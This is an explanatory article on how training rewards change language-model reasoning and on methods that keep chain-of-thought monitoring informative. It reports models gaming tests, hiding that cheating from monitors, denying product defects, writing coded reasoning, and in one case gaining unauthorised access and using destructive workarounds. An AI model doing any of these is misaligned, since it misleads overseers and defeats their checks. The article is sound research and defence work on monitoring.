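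Astra's decline looks more like the effect of a length penalty than of a content penalty. Under a content penalty, Anwar and colleagues' coding models wrote longer reasoning that looked complete but left out the cheat, whereas Astra mostly wrote less. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning became both shorter and more controllable under a length penalty, so a reward for brevity in Astra's training could account for part of both changes. OpenAI doesn't mention such a reward when it discusses causes in the system card, and it isn't clear whether the company would count one as direct grading.

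The results on the health questions most resemble what scoring might produce, because the reasoning was long enough to mention the influence but left it out. But Bürger and colleagues saw similar omissions in models whose reasoning nobody had penalised for the experiment. Astra's answers also cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. This is evidence against one kind of spillover, in which training teaches Astra to keep patients' opinions out of its answers and the habit spreads to its reasoning.

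Other kinds of spillover remain plausible. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on monitoring the chain of thought: models are getting better at working without one, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they now mix that reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so some of the pressure falls on text that resembles the private reasoning in purpose and style. A rule against scoring the chain of thought doesn't prevent this. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood Research judged that spillover and training on earlier models' outputs could easily matter more than the tiny amount of accidental grading.

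The rival causes can also reinforce each other. Suppose a model once had to write out ten steps to disable a safeguard and now needs to write only two. Weak pressure against incriminating text could remove those two steps without making the model fail, whereas the older model would have failed without its ten. The model's greater ability to work without a written chain of thought would then make the loss of visible reasoning possible, and scoring would help cause it. Measuring either change alone would miss this interaction, because the same pressure might have had almost no effect on the older model.

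The growth of no-CoT capability is the best-supported cause of Astra's shorter reasoning. In their later study of the model lifecycle, Pachocki and colleagues linked that growth to better initial training and to some architecture changes, so architecture is hard to rule out in general, even if Astra made only modest use of recurrent depth. OpenAI has found a correlation for the rise in controllability but has not established a cause. Direct scoring is the least-supported explanation for Astra, but almost all the evidence against it comes from the company that trained the model.

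Outsiders could not settle the matter by reading Astra's reasoning, even with full access, because the text would not show which rewards had shaped it. OpenAI could learn more by repeating part of the reinforcement learning with one reward removed and measuring controllability at each stage. But a copy trained without any score on its reasoning would still be indirectly exposed to scoring if, like Mythos Preview, it first learned from the transcripts of models whose reasoning had been scored.

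## Keeping rewards away from the reasoning

Developers who want a model's reasoning to stay informative try to keep training rewards from influencing it. They can hide the reasoning from the graders, limit which tokens or parameters a score affects, and test whether the reasoning still reveals misconduct.

### A rule against grading it

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they try not to score their models' reasoning. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not generally train models in ways that directly reward their reasoning for looking a particular way. It also says it does not train against monitors that read the chain of thought or the model's internal activity, with two exceptions. One was the technical error that exposed reasoning to reward code, and the other was a set of filters that could read the reasoning in earlier models' transcripts when Anthropic selected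 some of those transcripts as training examples.

Such a filter works much like a reward. If it removes every transcript whose reasoning mentions gaming a test, the new model imitates only the rest, as if the removed transcripts had scored 0 and the others 1. A commenter on Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accident suggested that imitating an earlier model's reasoning could be harmful even when that model was easy to monitor, because the new model might learn that its reasoning should look nice.

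Some developers exempt reasoning from a penalty they use elsewhere. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm", which tend to appear when a model reasons aloud in a reply that should be concise. The more of these words a correct reply contained, the lower its reward. Late in training, responses to mathematics problems contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without rewards for concision, partly because the responses were shorter. The penalty did not apply to responses in thinking mode on mathematics and reasoning tasks. By contrast, DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1 covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

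A rule against grading the reasoning can fail because of how the training software stores an attempt. The software may keep the prompt, reasoning, tool calls and answer in one transcript and pass all of it to the code that computes the reward. That does no harm if the code only checks the answer. But a language model that grades the transcript for honesty may read "I'll just return the two expected values" in the reasoning and deduct points.

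Stripping out the reasoning before grading prevents this only if the software finds all of it. An agent may reason again after every tool call, so removing only the first block leaves the later ones. And if a model writes some of its reasoning outside the tags meant to mark it, as some did in the equation experiment, the software will treat that reasoning as part of the answer.

Developers can automate the search for leaks, as OpenAI did when it scanned its past training. One check looks for reasoning text in the graders' inputs. Another replaces the reasoning in a stored attempt with reasoning from a different attempt and recomputes the reward. If an ordinary program does the grading, any change in the score reveals a leak. A language model can score the same text differently each time, so the developer has to compare the change with the variation between repeated gradings.

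Reading random samples by hand works only for large leaks. If reasoning reaches the graders in 0.1% of attempts, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding a case. But leaks tend to affect whole groups of tasks, so checking a few attempts from every task is more efficient than sampling the run at random.

Anthropic has found the rule hard to enforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August estimates of the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning. These range from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview, with 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and he describes them as lower bounds. More than once, the company believed it had removed almost every source of leakage, then found others. According to the same report, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured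 for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. A news item on the brokerage site Webull reports that new controls aim to reduce leakage to below 0.1% of episodes, which could still mean up to 10,000 episodes in a run of 10 million.

By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the leakage had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in its results on SHADE-Arena's secret side tasks. Anthropic saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The finding of damage is uncertain because there is no copy of the model trained without the leak to compare against, but it is a reason not to assume that leaks of a few percent are harmless.

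Federal Reserve members adjusted what they said at once, even though their transcripts would not be published for five years. A delay is just as weak a safeguard for a model if old transcripts are later used as training data, because filtering them today can shape how next year's model reasons.

### Rewarding only the answer's tokens

A score for the answer can change the reasoning in two ways, even when graders can't see the reasoning. One is that training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer. A developer can prevent this by applying the answer's score only to the answer's tokens, which is called masking.

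Masking every reward would be costly, because the model would no longer learn which reasoning leads to correct answers. A developer can instead let the task reward act on all the tokens and mask only the score for how the answer looks:

$$A_{\text{task}}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\Big] + A_{\text{look}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)$$

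As before, $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $o$ the output. $A_{\text{task}}$ is an attempt's task reward relative to the group's average, and $A_{\text{look}}$ is the equivalent for the score on the answer's appearance.

In the earlier example of the leaked scores, a penalty on the summary lowered the reward for attempts whose reasoning mentioned the scores. When the two rewards are separated, the reasoning receives only the task reward, which is the same whether or not it mentions the scores, so training doesn't directly favour reasoning that leaves them out.

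This works only if the developer can separate the reward for being correct from the reward for sounding acceptable. A preference model may give one number that reflects both. The developer then has to apply that number to the reasoning or lose whatever the model could have learned from it about reasoning well.

Masking also leaves open the second route, through shared parameters. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured what happens to the reasoning under masking. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight responses and compared them in pairs to judge which argued best. In one run, the reward applied only to the answer's tokens. In another, the reward also applied to the reasoning's tokens, as did a length penalty.

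| Change during training | Reward on answer tokens only | Reward on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | −32% | +47% |
| Length of answer | +38% | +17% |
| Shared vocabulary of reasoning and answer | −35% | +4% |

With masking, the reasoning shrank from 392 words to 265, although the reward never acted on it directly. A separate training term pulled both texts towards the original model's style, which should have limited the change. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say the loss of shared vocabulary is consistent with spillover through shared parameters. They warn that masking may separate the justification a model writes from the verdict it gives.

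The experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning became harder to monitor. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure of whether an answer follows from the reasoning, and it may have fallen partly because the reasoning was shorter. Each version also had only one training run. The results do show that masking alone doesn't prevent the reasoning from changing.

Masks can also fail because of bugs. Mowshowitz describes one that occurred while Anthropic was training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some training examples contained misbehaviour that Anthropic had written into the model's turns, followed by the model reporting it. The model was supposed to learn only the reporting, but the bug gave the misbehaviour full weight too. The early version of the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue misbehaviour that researchers had started for it.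 Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the error. A similar bug in a mask over reasoning would be harder to spot, because the reasoning might simply become cleaner.

### Separate parameters for reasoning and answer

To block the route through shared parameters, a developer can use one set of parameters, $\phi$, for the reasoning and another, $\psi$, for the answer. The update becomes

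$$A\Big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z \mid x) + \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(o \mid x, z)\Big]$$

Training the model not to mention leaked scores in its answers now changes only $\psi$, so the habit can't spread to the reasoning that way. But the answer's score, $A$, still multiplies the reasoning term, so reasoning that leads to clean answers still becomes more probable unless the developer also masks that part of the reward.

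| Safeguard | Grader scores the reasoning | Answer's score reinforces the reasoning | Habits spread through shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing reasoning from graders' inputs | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Masking the answer's score | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Separate parameters | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Masking and separate parameters | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended. Masking blocks the first route because a grader that is accidentally shown the reasoning can affect only the answer tokens. The task reward still has to reach the reasoning for the model to learn from it, so a flaw in that reward can affect what the model writes.

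Two full sets of parameters would need about twice the memory. Keeping most parameters fixed and adding a small trainable set for each kind of text would use less memory, but it would limit how much the model can learn. Either way, the model can't directly draw on what the reasoning parameters learn in training when it writes its answers. Developers would also have to decide which parameters to use for tool calls and messages to other agents, where models increasingly mix reasoning with output. If they later train a new model on complete transcripts with a single set of parameters, reasoning and output will share parameters again.

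Few measurements of separate parameters have been published. The design also shares a weakness with masking that better engineering can't easily remove, which is that the answer doesn't have to follow the reasoning. On the coding task, the parameters that write the answer could learn to return the two expected values whatever the reasoning recommended, because that takes no written steps. The reasoning would then describe an honest plan, and a monitor reading it would find nothing wrong.

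### Testing before and after each change

Because no method fully isolates the reasoning from rewards, a developer also has to measure whether the reasoning remains informative. The most useful comparison is between the model before and after a single training change, such as a new reward or a new set of examples, using the same tasks and the same monitor. If the developer makes many changes at once and monitorability falls, they can't tell which one to undo.

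The tasks should include some that the model can't do without written reasoning and some that it can. If monitorability falls only on tasks that don't need written reasoning, training has probably changed the model's habit of mentioning what it does. If it also falls on tasks that did need written reasoning, the developer should check whether the model can now do them without it, because a model that has learned to compute more without writing calls for a different response from one that has learned to disguise what it writes.

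Measuring how well a model can control its chain of thought (CoT controllability) can give further warning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI began including this measure in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on mathematics cut controllability more than tenfold in one open model with 7 billion parameters, whereas controllability rose in GPT-6 Astra. Developers therefore have to measure it at each stage.

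The monitor used for testing should have played no part in training, because a model trained against a monitor may learn what that monitor overlooks. An experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues shows a related problem with letting a model judge itself. When the trained models scored their own replies to people seeking advice, the one with rewards on all its tokens seemed slightly more direct than the one with masking, but a larger model that had taken no part in training found no reliable difference. Training also made the judge less consistent. It reached no consistent verdict on 47.3% of pairs of arguments written by people, up from 33.5% before training. A developer who used such a judge as the monitor could mistake changes in the monitor for changes in the reasoning.

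Anthropic similarly keeps its training monitors, audits and deployment monitors separate from training. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a small fixed test that reproduces it and try fixes against that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Results from the monitors still influence what Anthropic changes, but much less directly than a reward would.

During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself unauthorised access or used destructive workarounds. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for finishing the work, because that reward could have favoured more covert versions of it. Leaving the reward out removes the conflict between finishing the work and avoiding the penalty, which would otherwise encourage concealment. The method works only for behaviour the developer already knows about.

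When a monitor flags nothing, that is weak evidence of good behavior unless the developer has tested the monitor on known misconduct. In one such test, Anthropic's training monitor flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough for them to be treated as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task, or a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

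Small losses in detection are hard to measure. If a monitor catches 90% of misconduct before a training change and 85% after it, the developer would need about 700 cases of misconduct from each version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Five changes that each lowered detection by 2 percentage points could all pass such a test, even though detection fell from 90% to 80% overall. Developers should therefore compare each new version with a fixed early version as well as with the previous one.

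Rare admissions are even harder to detect. If a model mentions a worrying goal in one attempt in 1,000, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no mention, even before training suppresses any. Repeated testing of this kind uses computing time and delays training, especially when the admissions are rare.

### What developers give up

Developers who follow a rule against scoring the reasoning can't use some of the best evidence of misconduct to correct the model. A penalty did reduce cheating somewhat in Anwar and colleagues' coding task, so a developer who can't fix the outcome reward might be tempted to use one.

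The argument for not scoring the reasoning is that what it reveals is more useful for finding flaws than for assigning penalties. If the reasoning mentions a faulty test, the developer can fix that test for every later attempt, while a penalty only discourages similar attempts. In the coding task, fixing the reward worked far better than the penalty, and the penalty also hid most of the cheating that remained.

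Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and says that monitoring the text is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. It makes the narrower claim that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in Mythos Preview's reasoning, the model is probably not working through it in a long series of steps. The rule therefore protects incomplete evidence, so the case for the rule is weaker but still stands.

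Unscored reasoning can also contain harmful material. A model might work out how to make a dangerous chemical in its chain of thought and then decline to give the answer. A developer that hosts the model can hide the raw reasoning or filter its summary, which adds some cost and delay but doesn't train the model to reason differently. This doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes. Their developers have a stronger reason to train the reasoning to be harmless, as DeepSeek did, even if that makes it less informative.

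The study of miracle steps found that process rewards can also make models more accurate. Developers may be able to get some of this benefit by scoring a worked solution that the user sees, as Xie and colleagues did. But habits the model learns from this could still spread to its private reasoning.

The moral-dilemma experiment gives only mixed support for letting rewards reach the reasoning. Masked training lowered the model's accuracy at identifying the morals of fables from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the unmasked model scored 2.1 percentage points higher than the masked one. But when people asked for advice, the unmasked model accepted their framing of the problem 5.8 percentage points more often and was more likely to side with the person telling the story.

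The evidence for a strict rule against penalising incriminating content is stronger than the evidence for banning every process reward. Redwood Research's reviewer also thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on preventing any training on the reasoning, since other influences may do more damage than a small amount of such training. A developer with limited time may therefore gain more from measuring changes in the reasoning, whatever their cause, than from eliminating an already small amount of training on it.

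## Rewarding reasoning for what it reveals

If training will change a model's reasoning anyway, a developer could try to make that change useful. Anwar and colleagues propose scoring the reasoning on how well it predicts the model's output, whether that output is honest work or cheating.

### How the score works

As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The software then takes the output of one attempt and computes how likely the model would be to write it after that attempt's own reasoning, and after the reasoning from each of the other attempts. The score compares the first probability with the average:

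$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln p_i - \ln \bar{p}_i\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$'s output given that attempt's reasoning, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability of the same output given each chain of thought in the group, including attempt $i$'s own, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the list function. Given the reasoning from the first attempt, it would write that attempt's code with probability 0.8. Given the reasoning from the other three, it would write the same code with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean of the four probabilities is 0.3, so the part in brackets is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four probabilities were 0.8, it would be zero, because a reader could predict the code equally well from any of the four chains of thought. General remarks about the problem therefore add nothing to the reward.

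Each token of the output adds to the part in brackets, so a model could get a higher reward by writing longer code. Dividing by the length removes that advantage. For 50 tokens of code, 0.98 becomes about 0.02. In the coding task, Anwar and colleagues multiplied this value by 20 and capped it at 0.5, so this attempt would receive about 0.39, compared with 1 for passing the visible tests.

Averaged over many attempts, the part in brackets gives a low estimate of the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. Computing it requires neither a monitor nor labels marking which attempts were cheats. But reasoning can be informative about the output without revealing whether the model cheated. Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds informative text to the reasoning, an ideal monitor gets no worse at predicting any property of the output and gets better at predicting at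 least one. Training can also delete text, so the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement in practice.

### Adding the score to a penalty

Anwar and colleagues added this score to the reward on the three tasks where they had already trained models with a monitor's verdict. The table shows how the models behaved at the end of training, without the new score and then with it.

| Task | Cheated | Solved | Monitor was right |
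|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96.9% → 1.3% | 1.4% → 19.0% | 6.4% → 94.3% |
| Coding | 72.0% → 11.9% | 25.4% → 71.2% | 28.5% → 88.9% |
| Lean | 98.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 23.3% | 0.8% → 51.2% |

Cheating fell sharply on all three tasks. The monitor's accuracy is less informative, because it again depends on how often the model cheats. In the coding task, a monitor that flagged nothing would have been right 88.1% of the time, almost as often as the real one. In Lean, it would have been right 74.2% of the time, much more often than the real one. These results don't show that the monitor could catch the cheating that remained.

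Anwar and colleagues illustrate the change with a mathematics problem about melting snowballs. A model trained without the new score reasoned that half of the smaller snowball would remain, then answered −50, which exploited the flaw in the checker. A model trained with the score reasoned in much the same way and answered ½. The correct answer was ⅕, so the second model was also wrong, but its answer followed from its reasoning. The score gives little reward for an answer like −50 because the model could give it after almost any reasoning.

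The weight given to the score needs careful tuning. When it was too high in the coding task, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple reasoning and often produced output that didn't work even as a cheat. Adding the score to an accurate outcome reward could also reduce the number of problems a model solved, although tuning removed most of this drop.

### A version for repairing models

In their follow-up study, Anwar and colleagues used the score in a separate stage of training that did not reward the model for doing the task or for satisfying a monitor. They also made two changes to the method.

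The first change focuses training on the least informative reasoning. An average score can rise because already informative chains of thought improve, even if the ones that defeat a monitor don't. So the software caps scores at the 75th percentile within each group of attempts, and the model gains nothing by improving its best reasoning. In the tests on shortened reasoning, a version that used the plain average did worse in every comparison.

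The second change limits how far the model can alter what it does after a given chain of thought. The score uses the model's own probabilities, so a model could raise it with a private code, such as writing "carefully" before a cheat and "steadily" before honest work. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues measure how much the outputs after the same reasoning have changed:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_o \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x, z)} - 1$$

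Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current model's probability of giving output $o$ after prompt $x$ and reasoning $z$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before this stage of training. Suppose the earlier model wrote cheating code 1% of the time after some harmless-sounding reasoning, and the new model does so 50% of the time. If we treat all cheating code as one output and all honest code as another, the measure is about 24. A change from 50% to 60% would give only 0.04. In the main coding repair, the training software targeted an average of 0.4, which strongly discouraged giving old words new meanings, though the model could still choose different words.

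The limit has a weakness if the starting model is already damaged, because it preserves whatever connection that model had between its reasoning and its output, including any private code it had learned.

### What the repair recovered

Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair the coding model they had selected for heavy obfuscation. The table gives averages over five runs with the limit and three without it.

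| | Before repair | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Solved the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from 85% to 17% of all attempts. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but about 77% of its flags were correct.

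Without the limit, the model cheated less and the monitor caught a larger share of the cheating. This version had a better g-mean², about 0.44 compared with 0.36. But only 23% of the monitor's flags were correct, and most of the model's attempts were ordinary failures that passed neither set of tests. Results also varied widely between the three runs.

The customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects recovered more fully. With the limit, it denied known defects 24.5% of the time, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. Without the limit, the denials stopped. The 24.5% figure is uncertain because the rate had dropped to 14.1% earlier in the repair before rising, and it varied widely between runs.

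The third repair started from GPT-OSS-120B after the length penalty had shortened its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the repair restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. The median chain of thought grew from 261 tokens to 384, still less than half its original length, so the model evidently recovered many of the missing steps without returning to its old length. On competition mathematics, which wasn't part of the repair training, the repair restored only 23.6% of the lost monitorability. Accuracy there rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, far below the original 77.9%.

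This repair did not undo the model's greater control over its reasoning. The model followed restrictions on its chain of thought 6.1% of the time before the repair and 7.0% after it, adjusted for length. A developer who looked only at the missing steps would overlook that control.

The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests. After that, two monitors could better predict from its reasoning whether it would answer safely. The monitors' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on safe and unsafe answers, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points.

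The reasoning can also become padded. After 50 steps of this training, a 20-billion-parameter model's chains of thought on ethical questions grew from 33 sentences to 61. The share of eight-sentence stretches that clearly affected the answer fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. Anwar and colleagues stopped at 50 steps after seeing that further training made the text even longer.

### Revelation or replacement

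A cheating model can become easier to monitor in two ways. In *revelation*, it keeps cheating but describes the cheat in its reasoning. In *replacement*, it switches to different reasoning, which changes its behaviour. Both are scored equally, so the outcome depends on which one the model can reach more easily.

To find out what had happened to the coding model, Anwar and colleagues had the damaged and repaired models write code from each other's reasoning. The damaged model solved 12.0% of the problems from its own reasoning and 47.6% from the repaired model's. The repaired model solved 48.2% from its own reasoning and only 10.8% from the damaged model's. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the repaired model's reasoning. The damaged model could turn good reasoning into correct code, but it had mostly stopped writing good reasoning.

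Anwar and colleagues suggest that this replacement happened because the damaged model could still work honestly, while openly described cheating was harder for it to produce because the earlier training had penalised it. A model with no honest solution available might instead cheat openly, or not improve at all.

Replacement helps a developer who wants a better model, but it makes the method a poor way to investigate the old one. The repaired model cheated in about a quarter of its attempts, so studying it reveals little about a predecessor that cheated in 86%. Anyone trying to learn what a suspicious model had been doing would have to study it before the repair.

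There are also signs that the model revealed more, since the monitor caught a larger share of the cheating that remained. Part of that increase could have come from the removal of the best-hidden cheats. But in the customer-support experiment, Anwar and colleagues looked only at situations where the model lied both before and after the repair, and detection still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%. The model had probably begun to reveal lies it previously concealed.

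Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning more directly for what it reveals. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and run the model with and without it. A second model reads the reasoning from the run with the cue and predicts the answer from the run without it. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right, so it must show whether the cue changed the answer. If the reasoning fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the influence, and training then favours the rewritten version.

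On logical inference questions, the monitor went from catching 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's influenced answers to catching 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model was free to keep following the cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model reasons that it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's view. This correctly reports the cue's effect, because the model gives the opposite answer without the cue. But it may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

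The improvement was much smaller for cues that argue against an answer. Hase and Potts report that in Qwen3-235B, g-mean (the square root of g-mean²) rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. Training a model to disclose cues also didn't help a second model predict its answers to more general variations of a question. The larger model improved more on unfamiliar cues. Models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both started at 35%, and training raised the smaller one to 61% and the larger one to 70%.

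### Asking for transparency

A developer can also ask a model to say more. Yong and colleagues did this with the model they had fine-tuned on characters' voices. For hidden side tasks, they told it to reason about each task separately and explain how it reached the side task's answer. For questions with a hint, they told it to say when the hint had influenced its answer.

These prompts restored much of the lost monitorability. On one set of science questions with hints, the model returned to about its level before fine-tuning, and on another test it exceeded that level. But it became slightly harder to monitor on a test about advice based on the user's stored details. The model therefore scored low without a prompt partly because of what it tended to write, which an instruction could change.

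Prompts can also make the model disclose less. On side tasks, the fine-tuned model's average g-mean² was 0.68 with no instruction about disclosure and 0.22 when the prompt told it to hide its reasoning about the side task. Yong and colleagues caution that transparency prompts are not a reliable defence against a model that works against its monitor. The prompts also named the kind of influence to disclose, which a developer looking for unknown misconduct can't do. Hase and Potts tried several prompts on Qwen3-235B, including one that described their test in detail, but their training scored 25 points higher than the best prompt.

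### Informative text that nobody can read

Mutual information measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, not whether the words mean what they seem to mean. If a model always described honest work when it was about to cheat, and described cheating when it was about to work honestly, a reader who knew the pattern could tell exactly when it would cheat, but any other reader would be misled.

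Anwar and colleagues saw a version of this in the equation task, which rewarded the model for misleading the monitor. They added the new score in five runs of the 3-billion-parameter model. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor, wrote out nearly every step and solved almost all the equations. In three, it still misled the monitor to some extent, through omissions and mistakes that it ignored.

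The fifth run produced the coded text that made the model fail at the equations, and it had by far the highest mutual information. Its monitor was told to excuse missing steps, so leaving them out no longer worked well. Under those instructions, the new score encouraged coded text in this model but led the 7-billion-parameter model to reason openly.

One possible remedy is to compute the probabilities with a different model, such as the monitor, so that a code only the original model understood would receive no reward. Anwar and colleagues have not tried this, and they expect it to make the score harder to estimate and optimise. The limit in the follow-up study discourages new codes without using a different model, but they did not test it on the equation task.

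A model could also score well by copying its answer into its reasoning. In the Lean task, 53% of the chains of thought contained the complete final statement, compared with none of those from models trained on an accurate outcome reward. Most of this looked like drafting, since the copy typically began a little over halfway through the text. The model corrected its own draft in 4.8% of attempts, up from 0.5% with the accurate outcome reward. Deleting the copied passages barely changed the monitor's accuracy.

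Anwar and colleagues then told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the estimated mutual information was about a quarter higher. A judge found an explicit attempt to exploit the score in only about 1% of cases. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models seldom exploit the score. Still, the repetition suggests that a model which knows about the reward may adapt its text to it.

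### Whether this breaks the rule

The score is a process reward, so it breaks a rule against any scoring of the chain of thought. But it doesn't include a monitor's verdict, which is what makes content penalties dangerous. Training therefore doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor overlooks, and the model loses no reward for accurately describing a cheat. Hase and Potts's method does use another model's prediction, but it rewards the reasoning when that prediction is correct, not when it is favourable.

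The developer is still optimising the reasoning text, so it can no longer be treated as a by-product of solving the task. Because the model was trained to increase mutual information, a high value is no longer independent evidence that the reasoning is informative. The developer needs other tests, with monitors and tasks that weren't used in training. The reward code also has to receive the reasoning, which makes it harder to notice if the reasoning is leaking to another grader.

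The score also doesn't protect everything a developer might want to read. A sentence about a cheat that the model considers and rejects does little to predict the honest code that follows, and might even make that code slightly harder to predict. The corrections in the Lean task show that this kind of training can increase one sort of exploratory writing, but the experiments didn't count rejected exploits or expressions of doubt.

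It is also unclear how long a repair would last, because Anwar and colleagues did not resume training with a flawed outcome reward or a monitor penalty afterward, as a developer might when updating a model. Adding the score during such training worked well on the coding and mathematics tasks. On the equation task, however, the monitor still rejected 80% of the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning with the original monitor instructions.

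The largest model trained with either of these rewards had 235 billion parameters, and most of the experiments relied on damage the researchers had created or cues they had planted. Leading models pose a further difficulty because they can work out more without writing it down. A model that plans internally could earn the reward by stating its conclusion just before acting on it. A monitor could then predict the action, but the reasons for it would still be missing from the written reasoning.
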